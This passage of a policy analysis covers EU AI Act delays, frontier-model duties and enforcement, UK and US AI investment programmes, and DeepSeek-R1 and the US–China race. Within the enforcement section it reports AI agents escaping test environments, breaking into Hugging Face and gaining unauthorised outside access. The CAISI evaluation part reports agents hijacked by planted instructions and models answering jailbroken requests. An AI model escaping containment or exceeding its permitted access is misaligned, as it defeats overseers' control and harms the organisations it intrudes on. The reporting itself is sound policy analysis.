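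Draghi joined the campaign in September but asked for less. Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex that Draghi wanted to pause the high-risk rules and radically simplify the GDPR. According to Euronews (2025), he called the AI Act "another source of uncertainty" but also said that codes of practice had clarified responsibilities. A year earlier he had singled out the rules on the largest models, a different part of the Act from the one he now wanted to pause.

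The Commission gave way two months later, on 19 November 2025, when it proposed the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a single law to amend many parts of the Act. The proposal would tie the start of the high-risk rules to the completion of technical standards, with a final deadline in case the standards were never finished.

### What the EU adopted in 2026

Parliament and the member states reached a deal in May 2026, and Parliament adopted it on 16 June (European Parliament, 2026). The Council, where the member states vote, followed on 29 June, and the law took effect on 27 July, according to Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. Most of the high-risk rules would otherwise have begun six days later. Lawmakers had replaced the Commission's flexible start with fixed dates, which the Slovenian regulator AKOS lists in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

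| Duty or power | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on the original eight practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
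| High-risk uses such as hiring, education and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Bans on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) justifies the law on the grounds that delays had made the burden "heavier than expected". The standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national bodies that would check compliance. The argument is fair, since a company can hardly prove that it meets a requirement when nobody has settled how to meet it.

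However, governments were responsible for much of the delay. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for enforcement, though the deadline had been August 2025. Governments that dislike a rule have little reason to prepare for it if they can postpone it by failing to do so.

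### Simplification, delay and deregulation

European officials call the whole package "simplification", but it contains different kinds of change. Simplification in the strict sense lets a company meet the same duty with less work. A delay keeps the duty but makes it start later. Deregulation removes a duty, weakens it or applies it to fewer cases.

| Change | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive | Deregulation of a planned rule | People lose proposed help in proving a company's fault |
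| Later dates for high-risk systems | Delay | Most of the duties keep their content |
| Four more months to mark AI-generated content | Delay | Only systems already on the market benefit |
| Shorter registration for systems in high-risk fields that their makers judge safe | Simplification | Makers must still document their judgement and show it to authorities on request |
| Simpler quality management for all small and medium-sized companies | Mostly simplification | The duty remains in a lighter form, which previously only the smallest companies could use |
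| Transfer of machinery to its own safety law | Simplification, if the Commission finishes the job | The Commission must write the high-risk requirements into that law |
| Weaker duty on staff training | Deregulation | Companies must support "AI literacy" rather than ensure a sufficient level of it |
| Narrower definition of a "safety component" | Deregulation | Fewer systems inside products count as high-risk |
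| Wider permission to process sensitive personal data in order to detect bias | Deregulation of privacy, for a protective purpose | More companies may use the data, under the existing safeguards |
| New bans on sexual imagery | New regulation | Providers must also prevent foreseeable misuse |
| More powers for the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator | Stronger enforcement | It supervises more systems directly and can inspect companies |

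The effect of the machinery change depends on rules the Commission has yet to write. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the new law, the Commission must add the AI Act's high-risk requirements to the machinery rules, and these should apply by August 2028. If the Commission carries the requirements over in full, manufacturers will deal with one law instead of two and the public will lose no protection, but if it weakens them, the change will amount to deregulation.

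Parliament and the Council also restored, in weaker form, two duties that the Commission had wanted to remove. The Commission had proposed to drop the registration of systems that their makers judge safe, and to make governments rather than companies responsible for encouraging AI literacy.

In November 2025 more than 120 civil society groups described the Commission's plans, which also covered privacy law, as the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, made a more technical criticism of the Commission's wider programme. It wanted the Commission to be open about its deregulatory aims and to base reforms on a proper analysis of their effects, instead of deciding beforehand how much of the burden to cut.

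The Commission replied that it was making the law easier to apply without lowering protection, and the preamble to the final law repeats this claim. The claim is mostly true of the Act's requirements once they fully apply, but not of the period before then. Someone wrongly refused a job or a loan by a high-risk system in early 2027 will not have the protection they would have had under the original timetable. Laws against discrimination still apply, but mostly after the harm has occurred.

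### The rules that did not loosen

The Omnibus postponed the EU's safeguards on the use of AI to make decisions about people, but left the duties on developers of the most capable models in place. Trump had done almost the reverse in the United States, ending reporting by frontier developers but keeping many safeguards on how agencies use AI to make such decisions.

Those developers must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft and attack. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that a panel of outside experts can also alert the Commission to a dangerous model, which may lead the Commission to impose these duties on the model's developer.

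The Act leaves the detail to a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to models with systemic risk. Developers who sign it must analyse four dangers in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They write a safety framework, set an acceptable level of risk in advance, and test their models, normally with help from outside evaluators. They also give the AI Office a report when they release a model.

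OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that refuses must still obey the Act, but it has to show its compliance in some other way.

Much of this resembles what companies had promised at Seoul, including the freedom to set their own thresholds, but the Commission can now check whether they comply. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

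The Commission soon had reason to use its powers. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament as a member, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

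The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September Regnier, the spokesman who had ruled out a pause the year before, told reporters that developers should "get their house in order". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, also quoted his warning that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient (Constantin 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*).

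*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It was also asking about reports that newer models are harder to monitor. Several safety organisations, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, urged EU leaders to go further, using model evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to verify what companies report about themselves, because the strictest duties still rely on companies' own declarations.

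Enforcement faces a practical obstacle and a legal one. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the enforcement powers took effect. The unit has to question some of the world's richest companies about their most complicated products. Lawmakers acknowledged the problem in the Omnibus and told the Commission to give the AI Office enough money and technical experts, but they did not set a figure.

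The legal obstacle may be harder to overcome. The Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, and Constantin reported that lawyers think this prevents the regulator from acting on the two incidents. If they are right, the strongest frontier AI law does not cover a model that escapes during testing, which is one of the likelier ways for developers to lose control of a model. The Commission could still argue that a company that cannot contain its models in the laboratory is probably not managing the risks of the models it sells.

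### Does the AI Act explain Europe's lag?

The AI Act cannot have caused the productivity gap that Draghi measured. European productivity started to fall behind in the mid-1990s. The Act entered into force only weeks before Draghi published his report, and its first duties did not begin until 2025. Companies may react to a law before it applies, but the Commission did not propose the Act until 2021. The survey of companies that Draghi cited dates from 2023 and asked about regulation in general, so it provides very little evidence about AI rules.

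Draghi himself saw the root of the problem as an industrial structure that has barely changed. Carmakers have dominated European research spending for two decades, while the biggest American spenders, once car and drug companies, are now software and digital services companies. European companies spent about €270 billion less than American ones on research and innovation in 2021. The EU raises 5% of the world's venture capital, against 52% for the United States, and its AI start-ups attract 6% of global AI start-up funding, against 61% for American ones. European companies also pay two to three times as much for electricity as American companies, which makes data centres more expensive to run.

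Draghi argued that investors put less money into European start-ups partly because companies expanding across the EU face different rules and regulators in each country. A single AI law for all member states is a remedy for that problem, provided that national authorities apply it consistently. Without the AI Act, companies might have faced a separate AI law in every large member state.

The stronger argument against the Act is that its high-risk rules could raise future costs for companies that want to use AI, much as the GDPR may have done for data. Draghi cited research that the GDPR had raised the cost of data for European companies by about 20% compared with American ones. Morgan Lewis' *EU Parliament Publishes Report on Interaction Between EU Digital Regulations* (2025) reports that a study for the European Parliament found many digital duties reasonable individually but questioned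 their combined effect. ITIF's *Draghi's Competitiveness Report Shows Why the EU Needs a Pro-Innovation Approach* (2024) went further and argued that if a rule is too onerous for small companies, the EU should drop it for large ones too. That doesn't follow for rules on dangerous capabilities, because a large developer can do more harm and can more easily afford the tests.

None of this is a good reason to loosen the rules on frontier models. They apply to every developer that sells in Europe, and most of those developers are American, so the rules do little to disadvantage European developers in the European market. The rules would do more harm if American developers kept their best models out of Europe to avoid them. Heise online's *Draghi competition report* recorded Draghi's warning that the EU could become "completely dependent on AI models developed abroad", and a dependent customer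 has less room to insist on conditions.

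## AI as an opportunity: national plans, state-backed infrastructure and AI for science

Removing rules costs a government almost nothing, but governments that describe AI as an opportunity usually want to do more. They want companies to build AI in their country and public services to use it, so they offer land, electricity, data, money or guaranteed purchases. The sums they announce mix investors' pledges, budgeted public money and money already spent, and most of the largest figures are pledges.

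### The UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan

Shortly after Labour won the July 2024 election, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, asked Matt Clifford how Britain could build a competitive AI industry and spread the use of AI, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Clifford, a technology entrepreneur who chaired the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, had helped organise the Bletchley summit. The UK government published his answer, the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), on 13 January 2025.

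Clifford made 50 recommendations under three goals. The first was to lay foundations by expanding public computing power at least twentyfold by 2030, opening up public data and creating "AI Growth Zones" where data centres would get planning approval and electricity faster. The second was to spread AI through public services and the wider economy. The third was to make Britain "an AI maker, not an AI taker", with the state backing national champions.

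The prime minister, Keir Starmer, endorsed the plan the same day, calling AI "the defining opportunity of our generation" in the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan Government Response* (2025). Ministers accepted a few of the recommendations only in part, including a copyright-cleared set of British media for training models and easier immigration for graduates of top AI universities.

Clifford justified the spending as an "asymmetric bet", arguing that investing too little is riskier than investing too much. If AI progress slows, he said, Britain will still benefit from today's models and from its investment in infrastructure and talent. If progress continues, a country without a stake in advanced AI will leave decisions about science, technology and work to others.

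Rishi Sunak had reasoned in much the same way about extinction in 2023. Both men accepted that the future was uncertain and wanted to avoid the worse mistake, but Clifford thought the worse mistake was missing out. He compared only levels of investment, so he did not answer the 2023 argument about dangerous models.

Overinvesting also costs more than Clifford implied. He expected a pound spent on AI chips in 2030 to buy eight times as much computing power as before. The twentyfold expansion would then be affordable, at about two and a half times the original outlay, but chips bought early would lose most of their value within a few years.

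The government's launch announcement cited the International Monetary Fund's view that AI, if "fully embraced", could raise productivity by as much as 1.5 percentage points a year, and put the gain at up to £47 billion a year on average over a decade. The £47 billion is roughly 1.5% of British output, so it is mostly the productivity figure converted into pounds. It is an upper limit for AI in general and does not measure the effect of Clifford's recommendations.

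Safety has a small but respectable place in the plan. Clifford wrote that his ambitions "would not be credible" without certain strengths, including Britain's leadership on safety through AISI, and recommended that the government keep supporting and growing the institute. He also argued that hosting frontier companies would give Britain influence over the "values, safety and governance" of future AI. TechRepublic's *UK's New AI Action Plan Aims to Position Country as a Global* found few safety measures compared with those meant to boost innovation.

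A year later the government said it had met its commitments on 38 of the 50 actions, in the progress report on the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. The score flatters it a little, because several recommendations asked only for a plan or a set of guidelines. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) pointed out that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation, though it praised the use of AI on a third of chest X-rays in the National Health Service. Liz Kendall, who had succeeded Kyle, was by then lowering expectations about data centres. "We shouldn't try to outrun the US or China", Kendall said, as quoted in The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?*

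### What became of the frontier AI bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto had also promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In the King's Speech that July, which set out its legislative programme, the government repeated the aim more cautiously but listed no bill for it. In November 2024 Kyle said he would legislate the following year to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and to give AISI more independence.

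When the Action Plan came out, lawyers at Hogan Lovells still expected a narrow bill on advanced foundation models. But in its response to Clifford, the government promised only to "set out its approach" to regulation. In June 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had put off legislation for at least another year and now planned a broader bill that would also cover copyright.

By December 2026 the British government had moved further from passing its own AI law. It wanted international agreement first and hoped to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to get it, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Days later the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected mandatory independent testing in a BBC interview. He warned that Britain could lose access to new models because the United States and China dominate frontier development,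 Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported. Constantin noted that the interview followed a week of warnings from the prime minister and MI6, the foreign intelligence service.

A developer might delay a release to avoid a British test, but it would give up sales in what Kyle called the world's third largest AI market. The same developers already sell in the EU, where the Commission can evaluate their models. Reynolds's argument is also hard to reconcile with the inspection and testing powers that ministers had sought in October, because if a testing duty would drive developers away, a broad power to test them might do so too.

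The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argued that Britain did not have to choose between safeguards and growth. It said the country could gain the full benefits of AI only by spreading it through the economy, which would not happen if people did not trust it. In its view, recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments had already damaged that trust.

### Who pays for the infrastructure

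Private companies fund and build the data centres in Britain's Growth Zones, while the state offers planning support and better access to power. The first zone is at Culham in Oxfordshire, where the government wanted a private partner to start with 100 megawatts of capacity and grow to 500. According to an infographic on the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), there were five zones by January 2026, and investors had pledged £68 billion since the plan's launch. The title of City AM's *'Ambition and delivery are not aligned'* (2026) suggests that sceptics saw a gap between these pledges and results.

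Public computing is a smaller programme, but taxpayers fund it and its results are easier to measure. Capacity rose from 2 to 21 exaFLOPs between 2024 and 2025 (one exaFLOP is a billion billion operations per second), and the target for 2030 is 420. The Treasury set aside £2 billion for the Action Plan in June 2025. Some of the spending on computing reversed earlier cuts. Labour shelved £1.3 billion of its predecessor's computing projects in August 2024 and revived the largest, a supercomputer in Edinburgh, ten months later.

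The most publicised venture was Stargate, a US company formed by OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX. Donald Trump hosted its launch on 21 January 2025, the day after he revoked Biden's AI order. Its founders said they would invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years, including $100 billion immediately. The launch involved no federal money, but Trump offered help with electricity supply, and the city of Abilene, Texas, had granted tax relief to the first site, part of which was running by September 2025.

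The federal government has mainly contributed land and permits. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for data centres and power plants. The same month Trump ordered faster permits for large data centres and told officials to offer these projects financial support, which could include loans, grants and tax incentives.

Around the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, President Emmanuel Macron presented €109 billion of investment pledges for France, a large part of them from the United Arab Emirates and the Canadian investor Brookfield. Ursula von der Leyen launched InvestAI, an initiative to "mobilise" €200 billion. She attributed €150 billion of this to private pledges. The rest included a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The money would initially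 come from existing EU programmes, according to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025).

| Programme | Main funders | Public contribution | What they plan to build | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Growth Zones | Private developers | Planning support and access to power | Data centres | Government had named five zones by January 2026 |
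| UK public compute | Taxpayers | Part of £2 billion for the whole Action Plan | 420 exaFLOPs by 2030 | 21 exaFLOPs in 2025 |
| Stargate | OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle, MGX | No federal money at launch; local tax relief | $500 billion of data centres | Part of the Texas site was running by September 2025 |
| US federal sites | Private developers | Land, permits, possible financial support | Data centres and power plants | Energy Department chose four sites in July 2025 |
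| EU gigafactories | Private consortia | Up to €10 billion, mostly not yet committed | Up to seven computing centres | Bidding was still open in November 2026 |
| French pledges | Mostly private and foreign investors | €10 billion promised by the state bank Bpifrance | Data centres, including a very large campus near Paris | Partners planned to open the campus in 2028 |

### From €30 billion to €1 billion

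The headline figure for a state-backed programme can be mostly private money. On 30 July 2026 the EU opened bidding for up to seven AI gigafactories, a programme it presented as worth about €30 billion. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU and its member states would provide €10 billion and private investors €20 billion.

Member states must at least match what the EU pays, so the EU's share is about €5 billion. The project limits listed in Balkan Green Energy News' *EU opens AI Gigafactories call to spur over EUR 30 billion* (2026) add up to the same figure.

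| EU money | Up to four medium sites | Up to three large sites | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase | 4 × €100 million = €0.4 billion | 3 × €200 million = €0.6 billion | €1 billion |
| Expansion | 4 × €400 million = €1.6 billion | 3 × €800 million = €2.4 billion | €4 billion |

Only the funding in the first row is firm. The €4 billion for expansion depends on an EU budget for the years after 2027 that governments have not yet adopted, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026). The EU has therefore committed about 3% of the headline sum, or a little under 7% if member states match it.

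Even that billion is a promise to buy computing time later. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) lets the EU cover up to 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, either by paying for equipment or by agreeing in advance to buy computing time. The organisers chose advance purchase, so companies must finance construction and the EU pays once the machines work. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) gave mid-2028 as the target opening date.

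This arrangement protects taxpayers from paying for an unfinished centre, but companies must take most of the risk. Companies had proposed 76 projects worth more than €230 billion in an earlier survey of interest, according to the trade site Renewable Energy Industry, but expressing interest was free. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that by late October 2026 the organisers had received no bids and had moved the November deadline to 3 December. Bidders often wait until the last moment, so the lack of bids alone is weak evidence that companies have lost interest.

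The organisers announced another delay in November, giving bidders for the medium-sized sites until February 2027 because member states needed more time to approve their own contributions, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). EuroHPC, the joint European body that runs the programme, has made more progress with its older public supercomputers. One of them, JUPITER in Germany, ranked among the world's ten most powerful in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

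It is also unclear how much independence the gigafactories would give the EU. Stan pointed out that the chips will come from America. Open Future, a European think tank, found that the rules let global cloud companies become major customers and exempt some of their services from the sites' sovereignty conditions. These customers could make a site profitable, but they are often the companies the EU wants to depend on less.

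### AI for science: the Genesis Mission

Governments also want AI to speed up research. The largest such programme is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025 and compared in urgency to the Manhattan Project. It is run by the Department of Energy, whose 17 national laboratories own some of the world's fastest supercomputers. The department aims to double the productivity of American research and engineering within a decade.

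Trump told the department to build an "American Science and Security Platform" that combines the laboratories' computers, secure cloud services, scientific data and AI models trained for particular fields. The data would include results the government already holds, some of them not public, and data from companies and simulations. In materials research, for example, a model trained on past experiments might propose a new alloy. An AI agent could simulate its properties, a robotic laboratory could make and test a sample, and the result would be added to the data for the next attempt. The hope is that laboratories could complete more of these cycles.

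The order gave the department 60 days to identify at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors, and 120 days to choose its first datasets and models. The department had 240 days to review the laboratories' capacity for automated experiments. It was to try to demonstrate a working version of the platform on at least one challenge within 270 days, by 21 August 2026. The work depended on available funds, because an executive order cannot appropriate money.

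The early results were mostly organisational. In December 2025 the department announced more than $320 million of investments and agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In February 2026 it published 26 challenges. Even a successful demonstration would fall far short of doubling productivity. To show a doubling, the department would have to compare the platform's results with what the same scientists and money would have achieved without it.

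The Genesis Mission has stronger safeguards against theft than against accidents. Trump required checks on users, cybersecurity and controls on sensitive data, but he did not require a general assessment of whether the new models could cause catastrophic harm. This gap matters most in biotechnology, where a system that designs useful proteins might also help someone design harmful ones.

### Can a government pursue both?

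President Biden's order on AI infrastructure is good evidence that a government can combine opportunity with safety. Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on 14 January 2025, six days before leaving office. He directed the Defense and Energy departments each to find at least three federal sites where companies could build data centres for frontier AI. He wanted construction to start by the beginning of 2026 and the centres to be fully running by the end of 2027. Much of what Trump later did with federal land therefore continued Biden's policy.

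Biden's order attached conditions to the land it offered. Companies had to pay the full cost of their facilities, bring enough new clean power to match their needs, meet security standards and work with the US AI Safety Institute on evaluating the national security risks of models on the sites. These conditions were closer to lease terms than to regulation, because a company could avoid them by building elsewhere. Trump revoked the order in July 2025, before any company had built under it, so it is unknown whether the conditions would have deterred developers. His replacement order kept the offer of land and faster permits but dropped the duty to help with evaluations.

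Britain could have bargained similarly at Culham. In its response to Clifford, the government said the partnership there must benefit the local area, fusion research and national AI infrastructure. It did not list access to models for testing, even though companies that need scarce power and planning approval have reason to accept that condition.

Public computing for safety research is a harder case, because safety tests compete with start-ups for time on the same supercomputers. Britain has given its AI safety institute priority access to the national AI Research Resource since 2023. The conflict becomes easier to manage as public capacity grows. Reserving 1% of that capacity for safety research would have provided 0.02 exaFLOPs in 2024, and would provide 4.2 exaFLOPs in 2030 if Britain meets its target.

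The EU's gigafactory regulation sets aside computing time for EU-funded research projects, but none specifically for safety research. EuroHPC's governing board could reserve some, because the regulation lets it write special rules for strategic and security-related work. Lawmakers did provide specifically for open models. They allowed free computing time for European projects that build "open-frontier AI models", and required those projects to make the results widely available.

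The two aims can conflict over open models. These models let researchers and small companies work without depending on an American supplier, but once developers publish the trained parameters, nobody can recall them after discovering a danger. The British committee listed weak safeguards for such "irreversible release" among its ten gaps. The AI Act would still require developers of the most capable open models to assess systemic risks. The EU, as a funder, could also make free computing time conditional on an independent test before release.

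## The race with China and the release of DeepSeek-R1

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, published R1, an open model that matched OpenAI's o1 at mathematics and came close to it at programming. R1 did more than any other open model to change how governments talked about AI. Its success strengthened an older argument that the United States is racing China to build the most capable AI and so should avoid rules that slow its developers down.

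### How R1 learned to reason

A reasoning model writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers, which lets it try an approach, find a mistake and start again. OpenAI released o1, the first well-known reasoning model, in 2024 but kept its training method secret.

DeepSeek published its own method. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started with V3, a general model that the company had released the month before, and improved it through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards. They chose mathematics, programming and logic questions because a computer can check the answers. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and the training program rewarded the correct ones. It then scored each attempt against the rest of the group:

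score = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The program adjusts the model to make attempts with positive scores more likely. A rare success on a hard question therefore has a large effect on the model, while a question that the model always gets right has none.

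The researchers did not show the model worked solutions at this stage, but its answers grew longer and it began to check its own work. Its accuracy on the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model was built on V3, which had already been trained on a lot of mathematical text from the web, some of it written by OpenAI's models. This first version's answers were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek added readable examples and further training that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

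| Test | Subject | OpenAI o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces | Programming contests (rating) | 2061 | 2029 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 47.0% | 30.1% |

DeepSeek had trouble using o1 from mainland China, so it took the model's scores from OpenAI's own reports. The test conditions may therefore have differed slightly.

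Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek let anyone download R1's weights, modify them and build products with them. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that this was dangerous because attackers could get R1 to produce plans for making explosives, and further training could remove its safeguards.

### What the training cost left out

Many reports gave the cost of R1 as less than $6 million. That figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and refers to V3, an earlier model. Training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, which DeepSeek priced at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, or $5.576 million. The company later put the additional training for R1 at 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000, for a total of about $5.9 million.

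This is roughly what someone who already knew the training method would pay to repeat the final training runs on rented chips. It excludes salaries, the purchase of DeepSeek's own chips and the experiments that led to the method, including trials on a smaller model.

The efficiency gain was still impressive. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compared V3 with a Llama model from Meta that performed about as well or worse. Meta had used 30.84 million chip-hours to train its model, about eleven times as many as DeepSeek reported for V3, and had used better chips. Some people doubted DeepSeek's figures.

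### The reaction in January 2025

Investors sold shares in Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, on 27 January, a week after R1's release. DeepSeek's app had by then reached the top of Apple's American download chart, and investors apparently feared that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips. Nvidia's shares closed down 16.86%. The company lost $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss by any company, according to Investing.com's *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025).

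That evening Donald Trump told Republican members of Congress that R1 should be a "wake-up call for our industries". He also called it a positive development, since American companies could use cheaper methods too. David Sacks, his adviser on AI, wrote that R1 showed Trump had been right to revoke Biden's AI order. He said the order had held back American companies regardless of whether China would hold back its own. At his confirmation hearing two days later, Howard Lutnick, the nominee for commerce secretary, accused DeepSeek of stealing American technology and getting around chip controls.

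European officials at first worried more about privacy and censorship than about competition. Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, warned that the model had built-in censorship and that the government had not had time to understand it fully. In Brussels, Thomas Regnier of the European Commission said services offered in Europe would have to respect European rules. The French data protection authority, CNIL, said it would question DeepSeek about how its system handled personal data. Two weeks later, however, Ursula von der Leyen told the Paris summit that the AI race was far from over.

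### Did R1 cause the turn?

| Date | Decision | Connection to R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | France names its meeting the AI Action Summit | None: before the release |
| 9 September 2024 | Mario Draghi publishes his report on competitiveness | None: before the release |
| 13 January 2025 | The UK publishes its AI Opportunities Action Plan | None: a week before the release |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's AI order | None: the day of the release |
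| 23 January 2025 | Trump orders a review of Biden-era AI policies | Unlikely: four days before the market fell |
| 30 January 2025 | Italy's privacy regulator blocks the DeepSeek app | Direct |
| 4 February 2025 | Australia bans DeepSeek from government devices | Direct |
| April 2025 | The US halts sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China | Likely: members of Congress had asked for this and cited DeepSeek |
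| July 2025 | America's AI Action Plan tells CAISI to evaluate Chinese models | Likely |
| November 2025 | The European Commission proposes to delay parts of the AI Act | Weak: officials mainly blamed late standards |

R1 cannot have started the turn, because several of the most important decisions came first. Sacks used R1 to defend a revocation that Trump had signed before most Americans had heard of DeepSeek. R1 may have made it harder to argue for new safety rules afterwards, but it most clearly influenced decisions to restrict a Chinese app and chips and to expand government testing.

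### How far behind are Chinese models?

In September 2025, CAISI, the US testing centre, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model cost 35% less to use, on average, for similar performance.

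The gap in safeguards was much larger. When testers used a common technique to get round refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. Downloads of DeepSeek models had nevertheless risen by nearly 1,000% since January.

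Lutnick, by then commerce secretary, said the results showed DeepSeek "trailing far behind". If so, that weakens the race argument, because a country with a comfortable lead can give up some of it for testing.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put the model, which CAISI evaluated in April 2026, about eight months behind the American frontier, though it was the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI's estimate is probably better, because CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some non-public ones that developers could not have trained on. On CAISI's combined scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were about twelve times as high as V4's.

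The price advantage had also reversed. V4 was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were Chinese, but they were still some months behind the strongest American systems. Chinese models could still lead in adoption because they were cheap and anyone could modify them.

### The race argument, premise by premise

The race argument against safety rules starts from the claim that advanced AI will give the leading country a large economic and military advantage. This claim is plausible but uncertain. It is also a reason to fear accidents, since a system powerful enough to decide a contest between states could also do great damage.

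The race argument also assumes that China is close enough for a short delay to matter. R1 supports this, and an eight-month gap is small. But Biden's reporting duty, at about 5,000 staff hours a year for the whole industry, could hardly have shortened an eight-month lead noticeably. A rule that held back every new model for six months could use up most of it. The race argument is a good reason to limit the delay that safety rules cause, but it does not show that every rule causes too much.

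Supporters also assume that China would not match American restraint. Yet since August 2023 China has required companies to pass a security assessment before they offer the public AI services that could influence opinion. The assessments deal mostly with political content, so they offer little protection against catastrophe, but Chinese developers too work under rules that can delay a release. DeepSeek's chief executive, however, said that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", as quoted in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*.

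The last premise is that the world is safer if the United States wins. Many people who worry about catastrophic risk agree, because they don't trust an authoritarian government with such power. But an American win helps only if the developers can control what they build, because a model that escaped their control would be dangerous whichever country they worked in.

Critics reply that racing itself raises the risk. Suppose an American and a Chinese developer could each spend three months testing a new model. If both do, neither gains on the other and both release safer systems. If only one does, it falls three months behind. Each is therefore tempted to skip the tests, and if both skip them, they end up level but with more dangerous models. An agreement that each side could verify would remove the temptation.

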